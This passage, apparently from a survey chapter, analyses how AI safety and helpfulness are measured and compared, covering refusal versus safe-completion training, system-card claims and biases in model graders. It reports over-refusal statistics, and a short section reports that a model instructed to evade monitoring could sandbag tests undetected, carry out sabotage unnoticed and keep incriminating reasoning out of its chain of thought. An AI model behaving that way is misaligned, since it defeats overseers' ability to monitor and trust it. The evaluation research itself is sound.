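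Multiplying the scores also favours balance more than adding them does. In the earlier example, two models each scored 90 on one objective and 30 on the other, and a third scored 55 on both. No weighted sum ranked the third model first, but the product does, because 55 × 55 is more than 90 × 30.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, the pretraining data and the rest of the training the same. They then sampled four answers per prompt from each version, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the intent is unclear), labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The experiment therefore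 measured safety and helpfulness on the same prompts.

The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. The refusal version had learned to give bare refusals, the response the scale ranks lowest, much as the human-feedback baseline in the constitutional AI experiment had learned to be evasive. It is also debatable whether a list of alternatives serves someone planning a crime better than a refusal does.

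Rating only the safe answers can distort the comparison too. Suppose a model answers 50 prompts perfectly and flatly refuses another 50, for an average of 2.5. If it starts giving unsafe answers to 20 of the prompts it used to refuse, those answers are no longer rated and the average rises to about 2.9, although no safe answer has improved. This effect can't explain a gain of a full point when the two versions are about equally safe, but it could contribute to smaller gains.

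The safe-completion version's one loss was on malicious requests about illegal activity, where it was slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious. An average over all prompts hides this loss, but if we treat safety on each kind of request as a separate objective, neither version dominates.

Yuan and colleagues also had three to five people compare the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated the safety of each answer and chose the more helpful one or declared a tie. The table also includes OpenAI's released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

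| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the average safety rating rose from 2.51 to 2.57 on a scale from 0 to 3, a gain of about 4.9 standard errors. The reported standard errors do not appear to account for several people rating each answer. But even if four reviewers always agreed, the standard errors would only double, and the gain would still be significant at the 5% level. The lead in helpfulness is far too large to be sampling noise.

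The safe-completion version therefore strictly dominates the refusal version on these prompts, according to these reviewers. This is fairly good evidence about the method because only the safety training differed. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and variation between training runs could explain some of the small gain in safety.

GPT-5 Thinking had safe-completion training and o3 had refusal training, but they also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The model grader rated GPT-5 Thinking 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. The controlled experiment showed no overall gain on malicious prompts, so there is little reason to attribute the 10-point difference to safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method suits stronger models especially well. This is plausible, but testing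 it would require a controlled comparison of two stronger models.

GPT-5 Thinking's failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking dominates o3 on this study's measures, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the alignment method.

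### System cards from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims a Pareto improvement for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The accompanying chart in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's testing and safeguards, plots how often models handle harmful requests safely against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures.

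Anthropic's 2026 results are less consistent. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, so neither model dominates the other on those tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It described the safety results of Mythos 5.1 as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. Newer models therefore do not always improve on both objectives, at least on the developers' own tests.

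OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks for Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to test whether it has fixed known problems, but it favours the new model. If an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of requests, independently of each other, then on a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally safe overall.

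The jailbreak tests have a similar bias, because OpenAI had attacking models write prompts to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI states that it therefore expected those models to score lower, and that the scores do not represent ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data. This tests whether Astra resists unfamiliar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Interpreting this difference also requires over-refusal rates on similar harmless requests, since a model that is more cautious overall would also refuse more jailbreaks.

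OpenAI uses hard prompts because models were scoring near the maximum on many of its older tests. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in outside content, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On a related test, Astra scored 99.99%, which leaves later models almost no room to show an improvement.

A test that is too easy makes dominance easier to claim. If two models get perfect scores on harmful requests, they tie on safety, and the one that refuses fewer harmless requests dominates. The models may still differ in safety, since a perfect score on a small test does not rule out occasional failures.

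Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on image prompts involving hate. OpenAI notes that the drop was not statistically significant, but this does not rule out a real loss.

If a model safely handles 99% of the harmful requests it recognises as tests and 90% of the others, and it recognises 80% of test prompts, it will score 97.2%. An older model that safely handles 95% in both cases will score lower, although it is safer in ordinary use.

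OpenAI searches Astra's chain of thought for reasoning about grading or monitoring, and warns that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show. The search only catches reasoning that the model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, so the search could easily miss some awareness of being tested.

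OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Those safeguards can block harmful requests that the model would answer, but they can also block harmless ones. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and evaluators running a test of long tasks reported refusals on about 35% of them.

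These figures are consistent with Anthropic's report of very low over-refusal, which covered other kinds of request. But a researcher who plotted only Anthropic's figure would badly misjudge how useful the product was to a biologist. Requests that Fable 5 declined could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Some testers counted Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score, so their point on a plot would represent a mixture of the two models. Anthropic later reduced the number of harmless requests that Fable 5.1's safeguards block, though these safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

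### Qualities that the plots leave out

OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither axis of Astra's safety chart measures this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Counting ease of monitoring as an objective makes the two models incomparable, even if Astra dominates on the chart.

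Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on five qualities. They applied each method to the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model with the same mixture of ordinary and safety data, which isolates the effect of the method better than comparing released models does. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each response, and ORPO combines preference training with imitation of good responses.

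A larger model judged most of the qualities by checking whether each response was at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity means offering guidance or an ethical alternative when refusing. These are the scores on one group of unfamiliar test sets:

| Method | Safety | Proactivity | Factuality | Conciseness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
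| PPO | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| KTO | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| ORPO | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

On safety and proactivity alone, DPO strictly dominates the other three methods. Adding conciseness makes it incomparable with all of them, because its responses were the most long-winded. With all five qualities, every method comes first on at least one and none dominates another. (PPO's lead in conciseness is uncertain. For responses sampled at a lower temperature, one table in the paper gives it 0.64 on familiar prompts and another gives it 0.31.)

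The same study shows that two-axis results can change with temperature. At low temperature, DPO answered fewer harmful requests than PPO but wrongly refused more ordinary ones (2.2% against 0.9%). At a higher temperature, PPO's wrongful refusal rate rose to 5.2% while DPO's stayed the same, so DPO dominated PPO on these two measures.

Changing the base model had an even larger effect. With LLaMA-7B, DPO answered 11% of harmful requests and KTO 29%, but KTO wrongly refused fewer ordinary prompts. With Qwen2, DPO answered 42% and KTO 17%, but DPO wrongly refused fewer. Neither method dominated the other on either base model, but their relative strengths reversed, so a developer who tested only one base model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which method is safer.

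Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured side effects directly in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to score four attributes from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named three attributes to change, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

They split the error into miscalibration and side effects. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the rewrite raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. Difficulty falls short by 0.1 of the 0.4 requested, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moves √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, of which 0.4 is at right angles to the request, so the side-effect score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

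Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but side effects improved only slightly. Even the best Llama model had a median side-effect score of 0.72. When users asked it for harder text without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. Requests that went against this tendency, such as for harder but less formal text, produced larger errors. A test that measured only the requested change would have shown the drop in miscalibration but missed the side effects, which were most of the problem.

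Chang and colleagues then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, using only difficulty and formality. Lower scores are better:

| What the training rewarded | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Low miscalibration | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Few side effects | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Low total error | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Rewarding only low miscalibration nearly halved miscalibration but more than doubled the side effects. Rewarding low total error produced a model that strictly dominates the first. These experiments show that optimising one measured quality can damage an unmeasured one, but they concern the style of rewritten text, so we can't use them to estimate how large the side effects of safety training are.

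The model trained on total error does not quite dominate the original model, because its side-effect score is 0.01 higher, a difference of about one standard error. The original model's side-effect score is also unfairly low, because in 13% of cases it copied the source text unchanged, which avoids side effects by ignoring the request.

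## Audits of language models used as graders

Many of the safety and refusal scores above come from a model grader, a language model prompted to label or rate each response. Unlike sampling noise, a grader's systematic errors do not average out over more prompts, and they can reverse a comparison if they affect one model more than the other.

### How grading errors change a pass rate

Suppose a grader labels each response harmless or harmful. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful. If a share θ of a model's responses is truly harmless, the grader will on average report a pass rate of

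p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀).

The first term counts harmless responses that pass, and the second counts harmful ones that pass by mistake. Here is an invented comparison in which A's harms are harder to spot, perhaps because A buries them in long, polite answers:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmless | 90% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reported as harmless | 90.5% | 89.0% |

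If A is also more helpful, the two models are really incomparable, but the scores show A strictly dominating B.

More prompts make this mistake more convincing. With 500 prompts per model, A's false lead of 1.5 points is less than one standard error, so a careful researcher would ignore it. With 10,000 prompts, the same lead is 3.5 standard errors and would easily pass the test for harmlessness.

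If the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, it could not reverse their order on average. The formula can be rewritten as p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Equal error rates therefore multiply the true gap between the models by J. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a ten-point gap shrinks to six points on average, and a small gap may be hard to distinguish from noise.

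A grader can reverse a comparison only if its error rates differ between the models, though the difference can be small. When 90% of responses are harmless, a one-point change in sensitivity changes the pass rate by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 points for specificity. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of one model's harmless responses and 8% of another's would therefore shift the comparison by 2.7 points.

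### A reversed sign on real data

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as graders. Each grader saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not the final answer letter, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler then used the answer key to measure how often each grader was wrong.

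On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. Both graders' labels wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, by 12.7 points with Mistral Large (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3) and by 11.5 points with Gemma 4 (95% interval 6.3 to 16.5).

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. At Gemma 3's true accuracy, this difference in sensitivity lowers its pass rate by about 18 points, far more than its real lead over Qwen. Specificity, the share of wrong answers rejected, was poor for both models but differed much less (0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma 3). On these figures, most of the distortion comes from the difference in sensitivity, although Fiedler emphasises Gemma 3's low specificity.

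Some of this may be a mismatch of definitions. The graders assessed the reasoning, while the answer key covers only the final letter, so a few of Gemma 3's correct answers may have had inadequate reasoning. The same can happen with harmlessness, for example if human raters judge whether a response could hurt someone and the grader is prompted to judge whether it breaks a written policy.

The discrepancies were less striking in the other subjects. In mathematics, Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points, but the graders' scores put it behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. In engineering, the true lead was 1.2 points, but Mistral Large's grades gave a lead of 9.3. Gemma 4's grades gave exactly 1.2, but only because they were too low for both models by about the same amount.

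This case study used small models and exam questions, so we can't use it to estimate how often safety graders reverse a comparison. Stronger graders should do so less often, at least where answers are objectively right or wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a benchmark of objective correctness, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model, to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On human preferences between chatbot answers, no grader scored above 0.51. Judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are often closer to these preferences than to judgements of objective correctness.

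### Correcting the pass rate

If researchers know a grader's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen derived this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. They estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set of responses that both people and the grader have labelled. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test prompts.

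In the invented example, using each model's own error rates correctly gives 0.405/0.45 = 90% for A and 0.69/0.75 = 92% for B. If the researchers have labels only for B's responses and use B's error rates for both models, A's corrected score becomes 0.705/0.75 = 94%, and its false lead grows from 1.5 points to 2.0. Using one model's error rates for both always divides the reported gap by J, so with a poor grader it can turn a small error into a large one.

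Reusing labels saves money. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad responses from the test set, provided the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is truly good. That condition fails whenever one model's harms are harder to spot than another's.

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, avoids this assumption. People label a random sample of the model's own responses, and the estimate is

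average human label + λ × (grader's pass rate on all responses − grader's pass rate on the labelled ones).

Suppose people judge 88% of the labelled responses harmless, while the grader passes 89% of the same labelled responses and 90.5% of all responses. The labelled sample was probably slightly worse than average, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate rises to 88.75%. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a very poor grader, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

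Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this method can be biased if the labelled responses are not representative of the tested ones. It also cannot use labels from another model. Fiedler proves that adjusting it to work with shared labels turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction, which divides by J.

These are Fiedler's estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points:

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
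|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from both models | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Prediction-powered, labels from both models | +14.2 | +13.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

With labels from only one model, the Rogan-Gladen correction made every estimate worse. With labels from both models, its biology intervals were about 100 points wide, because the graders barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4). Prediction-powered inference did well in mathematics. In biology, its estimates had the right sign but were nearly three times the true lead, and their intervals excluded it. Both biology estimates used the same calibration questions, so these failures are not independent.

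Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, the difference in J, and a confidence interval for that difference. These figures clearly indicated unequal error rates in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval included zero. The shared correction still produced a false lead there. Assuming equal error rates because a test found no significant difference is the same mistake as treating a non-significant loss of harmlessness as no loss.

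Corrections also require many human labels. Suppose people label 200 responses from each model in the invented example and the grader scores an unlimited number. If the two models' samples are independent, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points with prediction-powered inference and 2.9 with the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than either, with a standard error of about 4.4 points even if the researchers divide the labels optimally between harmful and harmless responses. Detecting the true gap of two points 80% of the time with a one-sided 5% test would take roughly 1,750 labels per model, even with prediction-powered inference.

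### Errors that spread across objectives

The same grader usually scores every objective, so its overall impression can influence scores for separate qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose method A is truly ten points more helpful than method B but two points less harmless, and the grader's score for each objective is four fifths that objective and one fifth the other. A's measured lead is then 7.6 points for helpfulness (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2) and 0.4 points for harmlessness (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2), so A appears to strictly dominate B even though there is a real trade-off between them.

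Halo can also make the random errors on two objectives move together, which makes dominance by chance more likely.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in a pre-registered audit, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve graders each scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times on five criteria. Halo was the average correlation between the residual scores on different criteria, after a statistical model removed the effects of essay quality and each grader's harshness. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

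In the planned comparison, the graders appeared to show more halo than trained human raters, who had averaged 0.15 on different essays, written in English. But when Sunkavalli had the graders score the same two sets of English essays as those raters, the graders showed less. Their median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, against 0.36 to 0.47 and 0.53 to 0.59 for the human raters. The human figures had risen only because the statistical model now included the graders' scores too. A halo figure therefore depends heavily on the essays, the criteria and the analysis, and can't be compared across studies. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether graders show more halo than people do.

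The same audit found that the harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000. A constant difference in harshness cancels if one grader scores both methods, but not if a researcher copies a baseline's scores from an older paper and grades the new method with a newer version of the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and a shift like that could create or hide dominance by changing the new method's scores on every objective at once.

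Graders may also disagree about what an objective means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six graders the same responses and asked yes-or-no questions about safety, helpfulness, refusal and three other criteria. One group of prompts concerned violence, crime and similar harms, and the other consisted of requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people.

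Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between graders and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For English responses about violence and crime, it was 0.60 on safety and 0.90 on refusal. For regulated advice and automated decisions, it was −0.04 on safety, even though pairs of graders gave the same label 74% of the time. (When most labels are the same, chance produces high raw agreement and alpha can look unduly low.) Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other graders labelled most of them safe.

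If one model gives detailed financial advice and another refers users to a professional, a grader that accepts such advice might rate the two equally safe and the first more helpful, so the first would dominate. Under Claude Haiku 4.5's stricter standard, the first would be more helpful but less safe, so the two would be incomparable. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which standard is right, but anyone who reports only one grader's verdict has chosen a standard without saying so.

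### What graders fail to notice

A grader's verdict should stay the same when a response is reworded without changing its meaning, and change when the meaning changes in a way that matters. Most audits test only the first requirement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They edited scientific claims to go beyond the evidence, had people confirm the direction of each change, and gave the claims to seven graders.

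The seven graders changed their verdict on only 32% of the edits that mattered, at settings where they kept it on about 94% of harmless edits. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the edits that mattered. The graders noticed 38% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases, 26% of those that stated it more firmly, and 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

A grader that misses such errors hides real differences between models. Suppose training makes a model more helpful partly by removing its hedges, so that 20 more answers in every 100 are overconfident. A grader that detected a fifth of them would count only four. The measured loss in accuracy could easily be non-significant, and anyone who treated that as a tie would conclude that the new model dominates the old one. The edits concerned scientific claims, so the figures may not apply to safety warnings, but when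 Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, they similarly found that it was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting missing warnings.

High agreement with a public benchmark does not rule this problem out, because a grader could score respectably on some benchmarks while paying little attention to content. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four benchmarks of paired responses, these predictors picked the preferred response 55% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. The highest figure was for human votes on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. In RewardBench, another benchmark, the preferred response is never much longer than the rejected one, a restriction meant to stop graders from succeeding by favouring length. As a result, always choosing the shorter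 response is right on about 60% of its pairs.

### Length, order and family

Early studies found that graders strongly favoured long answers. If a grader still has this bias, a method that makes responses longer will score higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it can falsely appear to dominate other methods.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 graders. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict stayed below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because the graders agreed with at least 79% of the human votes that favored one answer, and surface features alone predict 67% of such votes. Perhaps those predictions depend more on formatting than on length.

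*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the bias more directly by padding answers with filler. Llama and two Gemini graders preferred the padded versions, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When one answer was cut off, all of them usually, and correctly, preferred the complete one. A correlation across ordinary pairs can easily miss a weakness that padding exposes, so it makes sense for a study to run the padding test on its own grader.

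Order also matters when a grader compares two responses side by side. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time, although it gave nearly identical verdicts when they repeated the test. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a pure preference for one position. But if the two verdicts conflict, researchers usually record a tie, which can hide a real difference between the responses.

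Graders also tend to favour responses from their own model or related models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight showed this bias. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, so hiding them does not prevent it.

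Graders can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal and Rei (2026) used criteria that a computer program can check. When an output failed a criterion, a grader could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the output was its own. The grader's specificity therefore differs between models. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 20% of other models' failures and 30% of its own, and half of all outputs fail. The bias then raises its own pass rate by five points. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to ten points.

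A grader's preference for its own model family is harder to measure because some families really do write better responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared graders from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, none of which scored its own responses. Comparing each grader's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, but this measure mostly reflected the quality of the responses. Comparing how different graders treated the same family's responses instead showed a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and a range of 3.4 to 8.4 across the four families. Familiarity may explain part of this bias, since graders found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

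Other evidence suggests that graders don't always favor models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for its graders to report fewer failures for models from their own families. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma grader badly underrated a Gemma model.

A grader's preference for models from its own family is a greater problem when researchers compare released models from different companies than when they compare alignment methods. The methods usually start from the same base model, so this preference should mostly cancel. It may not cancel if one method trains on text written by the grader or a closely related model, because that method's responses will then resemble the grader's own writing more closely.

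### Remedies

One remedy for halo is to score each objective in a separate call, so that the grader doesn't write a harmlessness score just after a helpfulness score. In a follow-up test with six graders, Sunkavalli found that this reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and that five of the six graders improved. The test was not part of the registered plan, but the change is cheap and worth making. Separate calls cannot remove halo completely, because the grader still reads the whole response each time, and they don't correct a bias that affects only one objective. Averaging scores from repeated runs of the same call makes the score steadier but not more accurate.

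Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine graders on 1,000 labelled items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The number of independent votes to which k such graders are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.39),

which is about 2.2 for nine graders and can never exceed 2.6, however many one adds. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

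Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem even between different kinds of grader. They compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. Scoring one criterion at a time did not change the pattern. Some of these "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed and every grader would miss.

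Using several graders reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it, according to Pombal and Rei. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise results relative to a balanced panel. When graders apply different safety standards, averaging their scores produces a compromise that none of them applied. It would be more informative to report each grader's result separately and claim dominance only if it holds under all of them. Even this would not have helped in biology, where both of Fiedler's graders made the same mistake.

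Human labels are the only one of these remedies that can reveal an error shared by every grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why statistics that need no labels are a poor substitute. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for a grader's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, because it mostly reflected the design of the test. Checking the verdicts against labels showed that the grader accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the grader's 85 errors, so rewriting those five items could remove many of them.

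Researchers comparing two models should therefore have people label a random sample of each model's responses on each objective, and report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model and objective. If there are too few labels for a precise correction, they can at least calculate how large a difference in error rates between the models would erase the lead. If about 90% of responses are harmless, a 1.5-point lead on harmlessness disappears when the grader's sensitivity differs by 1.7 points between the models. Erasing a 15-point lead would take a difference of about 17 points, which a modest sample of labels could usually rule out.

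Steerable methods require many more labels. Comparing two methods at eleven preference vectors on two objectives gives 44 combinations, or 8,800 labels at 200 each. Researchers could label only the two ends and the middle of each front, but the grader's error rates may well change along the front, because settings that weight harmlessness more heavily also tend to produce more refusals.
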